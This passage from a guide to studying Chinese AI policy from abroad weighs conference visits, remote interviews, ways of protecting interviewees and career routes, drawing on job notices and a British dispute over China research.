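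*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, shows what a short visit can yield. Three of the four contributors travelled to Shanghai. The report mixes public facts with private remarks, and readers have to separate the two.

| Finding | Can a reader check it in public documents? |
|---|---|
| Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement | Yes, in the agreement and governments' announcements |
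| Huawei exhibited the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its AI chips | Yes, in Huawei's specifications, although these don't prove how well it works |
| Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones | The judgement comes from conversations with practitioners; published specifications allow a rough check |
| Removal from US sanctions and export-control lists is the goodwill gesture Chinese contacts most often request | No, this rests on conversation alone |
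| Laboratory leaders report no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download | No, this rests on conversation alone |

The last finding conflicts with July reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with major technology companies about limiting foreign access. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the report, offers three explanations: the laboratories have not yet been informed, officials disagree among themselves, or the planned restriction is narrower than a ban on open weights. A fourth possible explanation is that a laboratory leader who had come under pressure would have good reason not to tell a visitor from an American think tank.

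Chinese speakers can also use remarks to foreigners to send messages to foreign governments. The contributors went to Shanghai about two months before an expected summit between Donald Trump and Xi, when Chinese companies had good reason to hope that American visitors would carry their requests home. The request for delisting is therefore good evidence of what the companies wanted Washington to hear, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would give in return. Similarly, laboratory staff told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe by leaving less computing power for testing. They may be right, but the claim calls for the same caution because they also want more chips.

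People at the same conference can form different impressions. Graylin reports that contacts close to the regulators understand "safety" as security and control of information, and that laboratories give little priority to the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Paul Triolo, another contributor, calls Xi's remarks on AI safety "groundbreaking" and describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate advanced models. The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin also notes that some safety institutions are paying more attention to loss of control. Much of the difference probably comes from whom each of them met. Reading only one account would give a lopsided picture of China's priorities.

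Visitors can observe things as well as ask about them. Ran Guo, the third traveller, spent ten days at events in Beijing and Shanghai and visited a "trusted data space", where organisations develop products from one another's data without seeing the originals. It looked like an ordinary computer room with extra security settings. Guo heard that the main obstacle was incentives, since companies are reluctant to put their key data there. A reader is unlikely to find much about this problem in a plan that promotes data spaces.

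A ten-day trip depends on relationships built beforehand. Tyler Harlan, who studies China's energy transition, told the USCET webinar that a recent project felt like nine months of building relationships for one month of fieldwork. Taisu Zhang of Yale Law School said that researchers could once contact some institutions directly but now need a chain of personal connections to vouch for them. Zhang finds that being a Chinese citizen makes some contacts easier than they would be for a foreigner.

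Visitors are a selected group too. When ChinaFile, an online magazine, asked China specialists about going back to China, several former senior diplomats said they would return only on official passports, in delegations from prominent institutions or at the invitation of a body linked to the Chinese government. These arrangements offer some protection but give the host more influence over whom the visitor meets. Swiss China scholars told Swissinfo that monitoring affects research in China.

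Even a short visit carries some risk of detention. Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan on 3 June 2026. The US government says the detention is improper, and China says the analyst is suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case is a reason to consider the risk before accepting an invitation, though it does not show that AI researchers face the same treatment.

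### Remote interviews

A video call needs no visa, conference or host. The researcher, rather than an organiser, chooses whom to approach and what to discuss. Calls suit small questions that come up while reading, such as whether companies treat a recommended standard as compulsory, and the researcher can call again when a rule changes. The interviewee decides what the researcher may quote.

Remote interviews are hard to arrange because officials and compliance managers have little reason to accept a call from a stranger abroad. They therefore work best with people the researcher already knows, which favours those who built their networks when access was easier. SCRIPTS, a research centre in Berlin, makes this point about young scholars, who lack both older data and established contacts in China.

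Chinese people who now live abroad are easier to reach and may speak more openly. A former employee of a Chinese AI company can explain how the company prepared a security assessment two years ago, but may not know what regulators ask today. People who emigrated may also have been less happy with the system than those who stayed.

On a call, a researcher will find it harder to notice that someone has become uncomfortable, and can't know who else is in the room. Public online events, such as Carnegie China's series of virtual discussions on Chinese foreign policy, reveal even less because speakers know that anyone may be watching.

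### What only conversation supplies

Interviews are still worth doing despite these biases, because documents rarely explain motives, as Sheehan found with the clause on delivery workers.

Conversation can also correct a misreading that more reading would have reinforced. According to Graylin, Chinese laboratories use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system smart enough to do human work, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An American who found the phrase in a company's plans might think the company was racing to build superintelligence. Triolo describes foreign observers making a similar mistake about institutions. They kept asking where China's equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute was, when the work was spread across laboratories, universities and standards bodies. These organisations all had public records, but seeing their staff work together at the conference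 made the division of labour easier to recognise.

Disputes inside the government are the hardest subject. An interviewee who mentions one may be exaggerating it or taking a side, so the remark is best treated as a lead. If someone says that two agencies fought over a licensing clause, the analyst can look for changes between drafts, for articles by scholars close to either agency, and for a second person who did not hear the story from the first.

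### Protecting the people who talk

The newest guidance on these risks is *Secure Research on and in China: Lessons from Community Experiences* (Batke, Drinhausen and Impiombato, 2026), published on 28 October by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank. It summarises the discussion at a June workshop of academics, journalists, think-tank researchers and people from industry, and makes recommendations for scholars and their institutions. A workshop can collect the precautions that experienced people take and the trouble they have met, but it can't measure how much any precaution reduces the danger. That would require comparing researchers who took the precaution with similar researchers who did not. Participants may also never learn that the police visited someone they interviewed.

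*Navigating Through The Fog* (Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch and colleagues, 2025) also draws on researchers' experience, using the reflections of six scholars who study surveillance, censorship and other sensitive topics in China. Experience is still the best guide available, and much of the practical advice follows from how the risks arise.

**Consent.** A signed consent form protects the researcher's university but also leaves a record linking a named person to a foreign project. It may be safer to record spoken consent in notes that omit the interviewee's name. Jessica Teets of Middlebury College told the USCET webinar that scholars often have to explain Chinese conditions to their own university's review board. Interviewees should know who funds the work and where it will appear, and should be able to withdraw even after the conversation.

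**Anonymity.** In a small field, leaving out a name is not enough to protect a source. If only five people drafted a standard, "an engineer who helped to draft the standard" identifies the speaker to the other four. The date and city of a conversation can also identify someone, particularly when a conference has published its guest list. If the analyst has to describe a source so vaguely that readers can't weigh the claim, it is better to present the claim as unconfirmed.

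**Platform and place.** WeChat, China's main messaging app, is convenient for the interviewee but can be monitored. China blocks Signal, an encrypted app, so asking to use it may push the interviewee towards a workaround that attracts attention. The interviewee usually knows better than the researcher which option looks normal. Meetings in person may not be private either. The University of Geneva's *Use of digital tools (while in China)* warns that cameras, microphones or selected people monitor speeches and events in public spaces and universities, including lecture halls.

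Teets recommended keeping raw research data inside China to protect collaborators. This avoids exporting data that could expose them to legal trouble, but it leaves the material within reach of the police. The advice doesn't fit notes from remote interviews, which are abroad from the start. In both cases, the researcher can reduce the danger by leaving out names and details that the analysis doesn't need and keeping any list of identities separate from the notes.

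An analyst shouldn't ask for an unpublished draft or an internal document, because having it could endanger both the analyst and the contact. It isn't worth putting anyone at risk to ask a question that a public text can answer. Researchers also shouldn't press someone who has changed the subject or stopped replying, because a follow-up message can itself cause harm. Zhang asked researchers to be mindful that Chinese colleagues and contacts may face greater risks than before. Some of them will agree to talk out of friendship or politeness, so the researcher may have to be the one who decides against the interview.

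## Can someone build a career in this field from outside China?

Someone without old contacts in China can still find work in this field, because most employers advertise for people who can read Chinese rather than people who have lived there. Becoming an analyst who can explain how officials reach decisions is harder, and some of the obstacles are in the researcher's own country.

### What employers ask for

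80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* reports that more organisations do promising work on AI safety in and with China now than in early 2018. Twelve job, fellowship and internship notices from eight employers give a rough idea of what such organisations look for in applicants. Eleven were current in 2025 or 2026, and the other was online by November 2024. The sample is small and not random, and several of the jobs cover more than China. The table counts a requirement if it applies to at least one post in a notice.

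| Qualification | Required | Preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese language | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Earlier time in China | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Citizenship or an existing right to work | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| US security clearance, or eligibility for one | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Employers differ in how much Chinese they ask for. MERICS, a Berlin institute, required at least level 5 in the HSK, China's official test for foreign learners, for its 2025 vacancy *Analyst (m/f/d) Chinese Science, Technology and Innovation*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that hires remotely, suggested about level 4 for the "China-watching" post in its *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* listing. IAPS planned to test whether applicants could read policy documents, but expected even strong candidates to have some trouble without a dictionary or machine translation.

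Some jobs studying Chinese AI don't require Chinese. CSET's *Research Analysts* posting, which closed in July 2026, covered three research areas, two of which included Chinese AI. CSET asked for two years of research experience and familiarity with a statistical tool such as Python or R, but not Chinese, perhaps because the center publishes its own translations. Carnegie Endowment's *Junior Fellows Program*, a one-year scheme for new graduates, requires Mandarin for the Asia Program but lists only writing and research skills for the technology program.

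Employers less often require technical knowledge. RAND, a large American research organisation, required technical literacy in AI systems and computing infrastructure for its *AI Policy Resident* post (2026), but the job description doesn't mention China. For an earlier job, *Research Analyst*, it preferred people who knew China's chip supply chain and could do research in Chinese. MERICS was willing to hire someone who didn't yet know the basics of science and technology policy.

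None of the twelve notices lists earlier time in China, but other employers do want it. *China Subject Matter Expert*, an advertisement for work on foreign policy questions facing the US government, requires experience of living, working or studying in China. The US-China Business Council requires Mandarin for its *Business Advisory Services Manager* and strongly prefers people who have worked in China. MERICS once listed "experience in living in China and/or working on China-related issues" for a technology analyst, whereas in 2025 it asked for experience with Chinese primary sources. These two MERICS notices are too few to show a trend, and an employer may still favour a candidate who has lived in China without saying so in the advertisement.

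The right to work is a more common barrier than a security clearance. CSET does not sponsor visas for its analysts. MERICS (2026) requires interns to already have permission to work in Germany, and Carnegie China has the same rule for its interns in Singapore. IAPS can hire in most countries and may sponsor a visa. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has the strictest conditions. Its job posting, *Research Assistant/Policy Analyst, Security and Foreign Affairs* (2026), required applicants to be US citizens eligible for a Top Secret clearance.

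### Why newcomers lose the most

Trinkle, Garten and colleagues wrote *How to successfully carry out research on China in challenging times* (2022) as junior scholars while the pandemic still kept foreign researchers out of China. Doctoral students and postdocs lacked the data and contacts of established colleagues, and their funding ended on a fixed date. The usual substitutes for travel also had problems, because local assistants could get into trouble, Chinese academics were hard to befriend without meeting them, and people avoided sensitive subjects online.

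The borders have since reopened, but researchers still face deadlines. A project like Tyler Harlan's, with nine months of groundwork and one month of fieldwork, would take more than a quarter of a three-year doctorate, and the student might still come home without interviews. A think-tank analyst on a one-year contract could not attempt it.

In Times Higher Education's *A window from afar* (2023), Vilma Seeberg, who began research in China in the mid-1970s, described decades-long collaborations that still worked. William Hurst of Cambridge said that remotely collected data would not take a researcher far without a subtler understanding of the country. Kerry Brown of King's College London thought someone could be a very fine scholar without ever visiting China, "but only in a very defined area".

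Trinkle and colleagues responded by changing what they studied. One of them studied exchanges between Chinese and Hungarian economic reformers, which left records outside China. An AI analyst could similarly study how Chinese companies sell their models in Southeast Asia, where customers and regulators are easier to reach, though that would reveal little about how the CAC approves a chatbot in China.

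Senior scholars probably have less of an advantage in AI policy than in most of China studies. China's first detailed rules on algorithms date from 2021, so an official a scholar met in 2010 may know nothing about them. Long experience still helps in judging how ministries behave. Wagner and colleagues warn in the *China x AI Reference list* that even people who speak Chinese and have lived in China find it very hard to understand this subject deeply.

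Newcomers can sometimes gain access to Chinese contacts through an employer. The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative combines fieldwork with Chinese-language sources and data, and its team includes a research assistant and visiting researchers. Its co-director, Scott Singer, convenes track 2 dialogues. A junior colleague who helps prepare one may get to know the Chinese participants years before being able to invite them independently.

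### Pressure at home

A Council on Foreign Relations essay on academic exchange, written around the start of 2025, describes an invitation its author once received to lead young scholars to a health forum at the hosts' expense. Of the five people the author approached, two never answered and three were enthusiastic but withdrew within days. The author turned down the invitation, though nobody involved had trouble with a Chinese official.

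The essay attributes this caution partly to the Justice Department's China Initiative, which has since ended but led to failed prosecutions of academics in the United States. Some universities also fear losing federal research money, so they have tightened their rules on Chinese-funded flights, hotels and speaking fees or banned staff from accepting them. Junior researchers with no travel budget are the most likely to need a host to pay.

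US federal funding for research on China has also fallen. The first Trump administration suspended the Fulbright exchange programmes with China, and they were still suspended when the essay appeared. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement, but narrowed it to exclude the social sciences and any research outside government, so an American who studies AI regulation can no longer cite it when asking a Chinese institution for help.

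The effect of travel on a security clearance is harder to establish. Applicants for a US clearance have to declare foreign travel and close foreign contacts, so a year in China gives investigators more to check and may slow the process, though it is unclear how often this prevents someone from getting a job. The uncertainty alone could put off a student who hopes to work for the government, even though both RAND notices listed clearance only as a preference and most of the other employers did not mention it.

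Jobs can also disappear for reasons unrelated to access. Macro Polo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, closed in 2025 after eight years of research on China's economy and technology. According to its closing notice, the institute would focus its independent research on supporting its own programs as it continued "to diversify its scope". The notice mentions neither money nor politics, so the closure shouldn't be counted as a result of narrower access. Damien Ma, who founded Macro Polo according to Gavekal's *Damien Ma*, took over Carnegie China in December 2025. A research assistant whose employer closes has far less to offer another institution than a founder with a long record.

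The Wilson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, lost nearly all its staff in April 2025. Reuters' *Trump administration shutters DC foreign policy think tank Wilson Center* (2025) relayed a New York Times report that about 130 people had lost access to their email and would soon lose their jobs, after a government cost-cutting team turned its attention to the center. The cuts put more experienced people into the same job market as new graduates, although they were not a decision about China research.

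### A dispute in Britain

In November 2026 Times Higher Education published two opposing articles about China research in Britain. In *The UK is making it impossible to study China honestly*, Brown (2026) argues that scholars who don't treat China as an existential threat risk being publicly attacked as its apologists. Brown, who directs the Lau China Institute at King's, recalls a writer who claimed that Brown wanted Britain to adopt China's system of government. Brown had said the opposite in the debate the writer was referring to, and had written a book on why no other country could copy the system. When Brown complained, the writer publicly called him the "epitome of a traitorous academic".

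Brown's other main example is a small campaigning organisation's report that 99 per cent of the institute's funding came from a person with links to the Chinese Communist Party. Brown replies that most of the institute's income comes from student fees, followed by research grants, and that gifts from a Hong Kong businessman support about four academic posts. Brown says the donor agreements, once released, showed no influence over research. The two sides may have counted different things, since one donor can provide nearly all of an institute's gifts but a small share of its income. Brown also believes that the attacks have in effect ended large private gifts for China studies. This is plausible but is an inference about donors who never came forward.

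Sam Dunning (2026), in *The UK's China researchers need more courage*, accepts that access matters but wants more research on subjects the Party would prefer foreigners to leave alone. His main example is Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist in New Zealand who studied the United Front Work Department, the Party body that cultivates allies abroad. Within about a year, intruders broke into her office twice, burglars entered her house, and Chinese security agents questioned her friends. A mechanic then told her that someone had tampered with her tyres. Although Dunning's own team studies only events in Britain, it has faced attempted cyber attacks, and relatives have received strange messages.

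These cases are good evidence that some research leads to intimidation, but they don't show that other scholars avoid the subject to protect their visas. Dunning comes closer to showing this with the finding that some of the department's British allies have serious criminal records. Dunning writes that Chinese speakers could have seen this years ago, yet nobody had published it. They may have feared losing access, but they may also have lacked money or feared a libel case. The Japanese survey offers more direct support, since some respondents had dropped work because it was sensitive.

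Universities also have financial reasons for caution. *How a British university, a Chinese city and suspected intelligence agents fought* (UK-China Transparency, 2026) describes documents that the organisation, which Dunning runs, obtained from Nottingham's city council. Campaigners wanted the city to end its twinning with Ningbo, where the University of Nottingham has a campus. The university warned that taking a political position could cost it tens of millions of pounds a year.

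Which of these problems is worse for a newcomer to AI policy depends largely on the subject they choose. Someone who studies chatbot rules or technical standards can usually avoid the topics on Dunning's list, but someone who studies AI surveillance in Xinjiang can't, and should plan from the start to work without a visa. Either may face the hostility Brown describes, with less protection than an institute director has.

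### Three ways to start

The comparison below is an illustration, not a study of real careers. It uses a hypothetical graduate with intermediate Chinese who wants to explain how the CAC approves chatbots.

| | Document research from Washington or London | A post in Singapore | A period of study in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High rent, and continued language study alongside a job | Few junior posts, and the need for a right to work | Fees, and a year or more with little income |
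| Main risk | Mistaking the public record for the whole process | Learning more about the region than about Beijing | Questioning or detention, which is unlikely but serious, and harm to contacts |
| Claims it supports | What a rule requires, how the text changed and who argued in public | How Chinese experts explain policy abroad, and how neighbouring countries respond | How local academics, students and perhaps companies understand the rules |
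| What it closes off | Most direct evidence about motives and enforcement | Regular contact with officials in Washington, London or Beijing | Open work on sensitive subjects during the stay, and possibly some jobs that need clearance |

The first option is the clearest route to a salary. CSET offered $72,000 to $80,000, and the congressional commission offered research assistants $57,000. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, includes AI in China among the topics for its *Research Fellow* post, which has no strict educational requirements.

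Singapore suits people who already have some experience. The National University of Singapore's *Research Fellow (East Asian Institute)* post is almost exactly the right job because it covers China's AI and digital policy, but candidates needed a doctorate, at least six years' experience and the ability to analyse Chinese material. For its 2024 *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* post, Concordia AI required professional Mandarin and at least half the year in Singapore, and preferred citizens or permanent residents. Carnegie China's paid internships are a more realistic way in because they are open to students and recent graduates and don't require Chinese.

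Study in China can lead to work there. The Bush China Foundation's profile *Kwan Yee Ng* describes someone who took a master's degree at Peking University, worked on research with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi and became a senior program manager at Concordia AI. Such profiles leave out graduates who never found a similar job, so this one shows only that the route exists. Concordia has also recruited for its Beijing office. A machine-written summary of its job advert *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* lists a salary of $76,000 to $108,000 and a requirement to spend at least 70 per cent of the year in Beijing.

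Researchers can study Chinese in Taiwan instead of on the mainland. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Chinese Language Fellowship Program (2026-2027)* pays for full-time language study in Taiwan or China, with up to $50,000 for American doctoral students and up to $40,000 for master's students and recent graduates who plan a doctorate. Applicants need intermediate Chinese, and the fellowship doesn't fund research. A year in Taipei would improve a graduate's reading and conversation, but it wouldn't provide contacts at a mainland university or much practice with the Party's official terminology.

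Partnership with scholars in China can supply some of those contacts, but usually later in a career. *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy, 2024) presents a project between the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and Peking University. Twelve American scholars met seventeen Chinese scholars in Beijing in July 2023, and a second conference followed in Washington. The resulting book has three chapters on AI governance, one by Matt Sheehan and two by academics at Peking University. The participants were leading scholars backed by institutions and a foundation. A newcomer could start with a joint article on public documents, in which the Chinese partner helps interpret the terms and decides which questions are safe to ask.

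The imagined graduate should probably improve their Chinese first, since it is the qualification most of the twelve notices share. A stay in China is easier to fit in before a first job than after, and a student has an ordinary reason to be there. Anyone who may want a security clearance should ask the relevant employers about such a stay before accepting a place.
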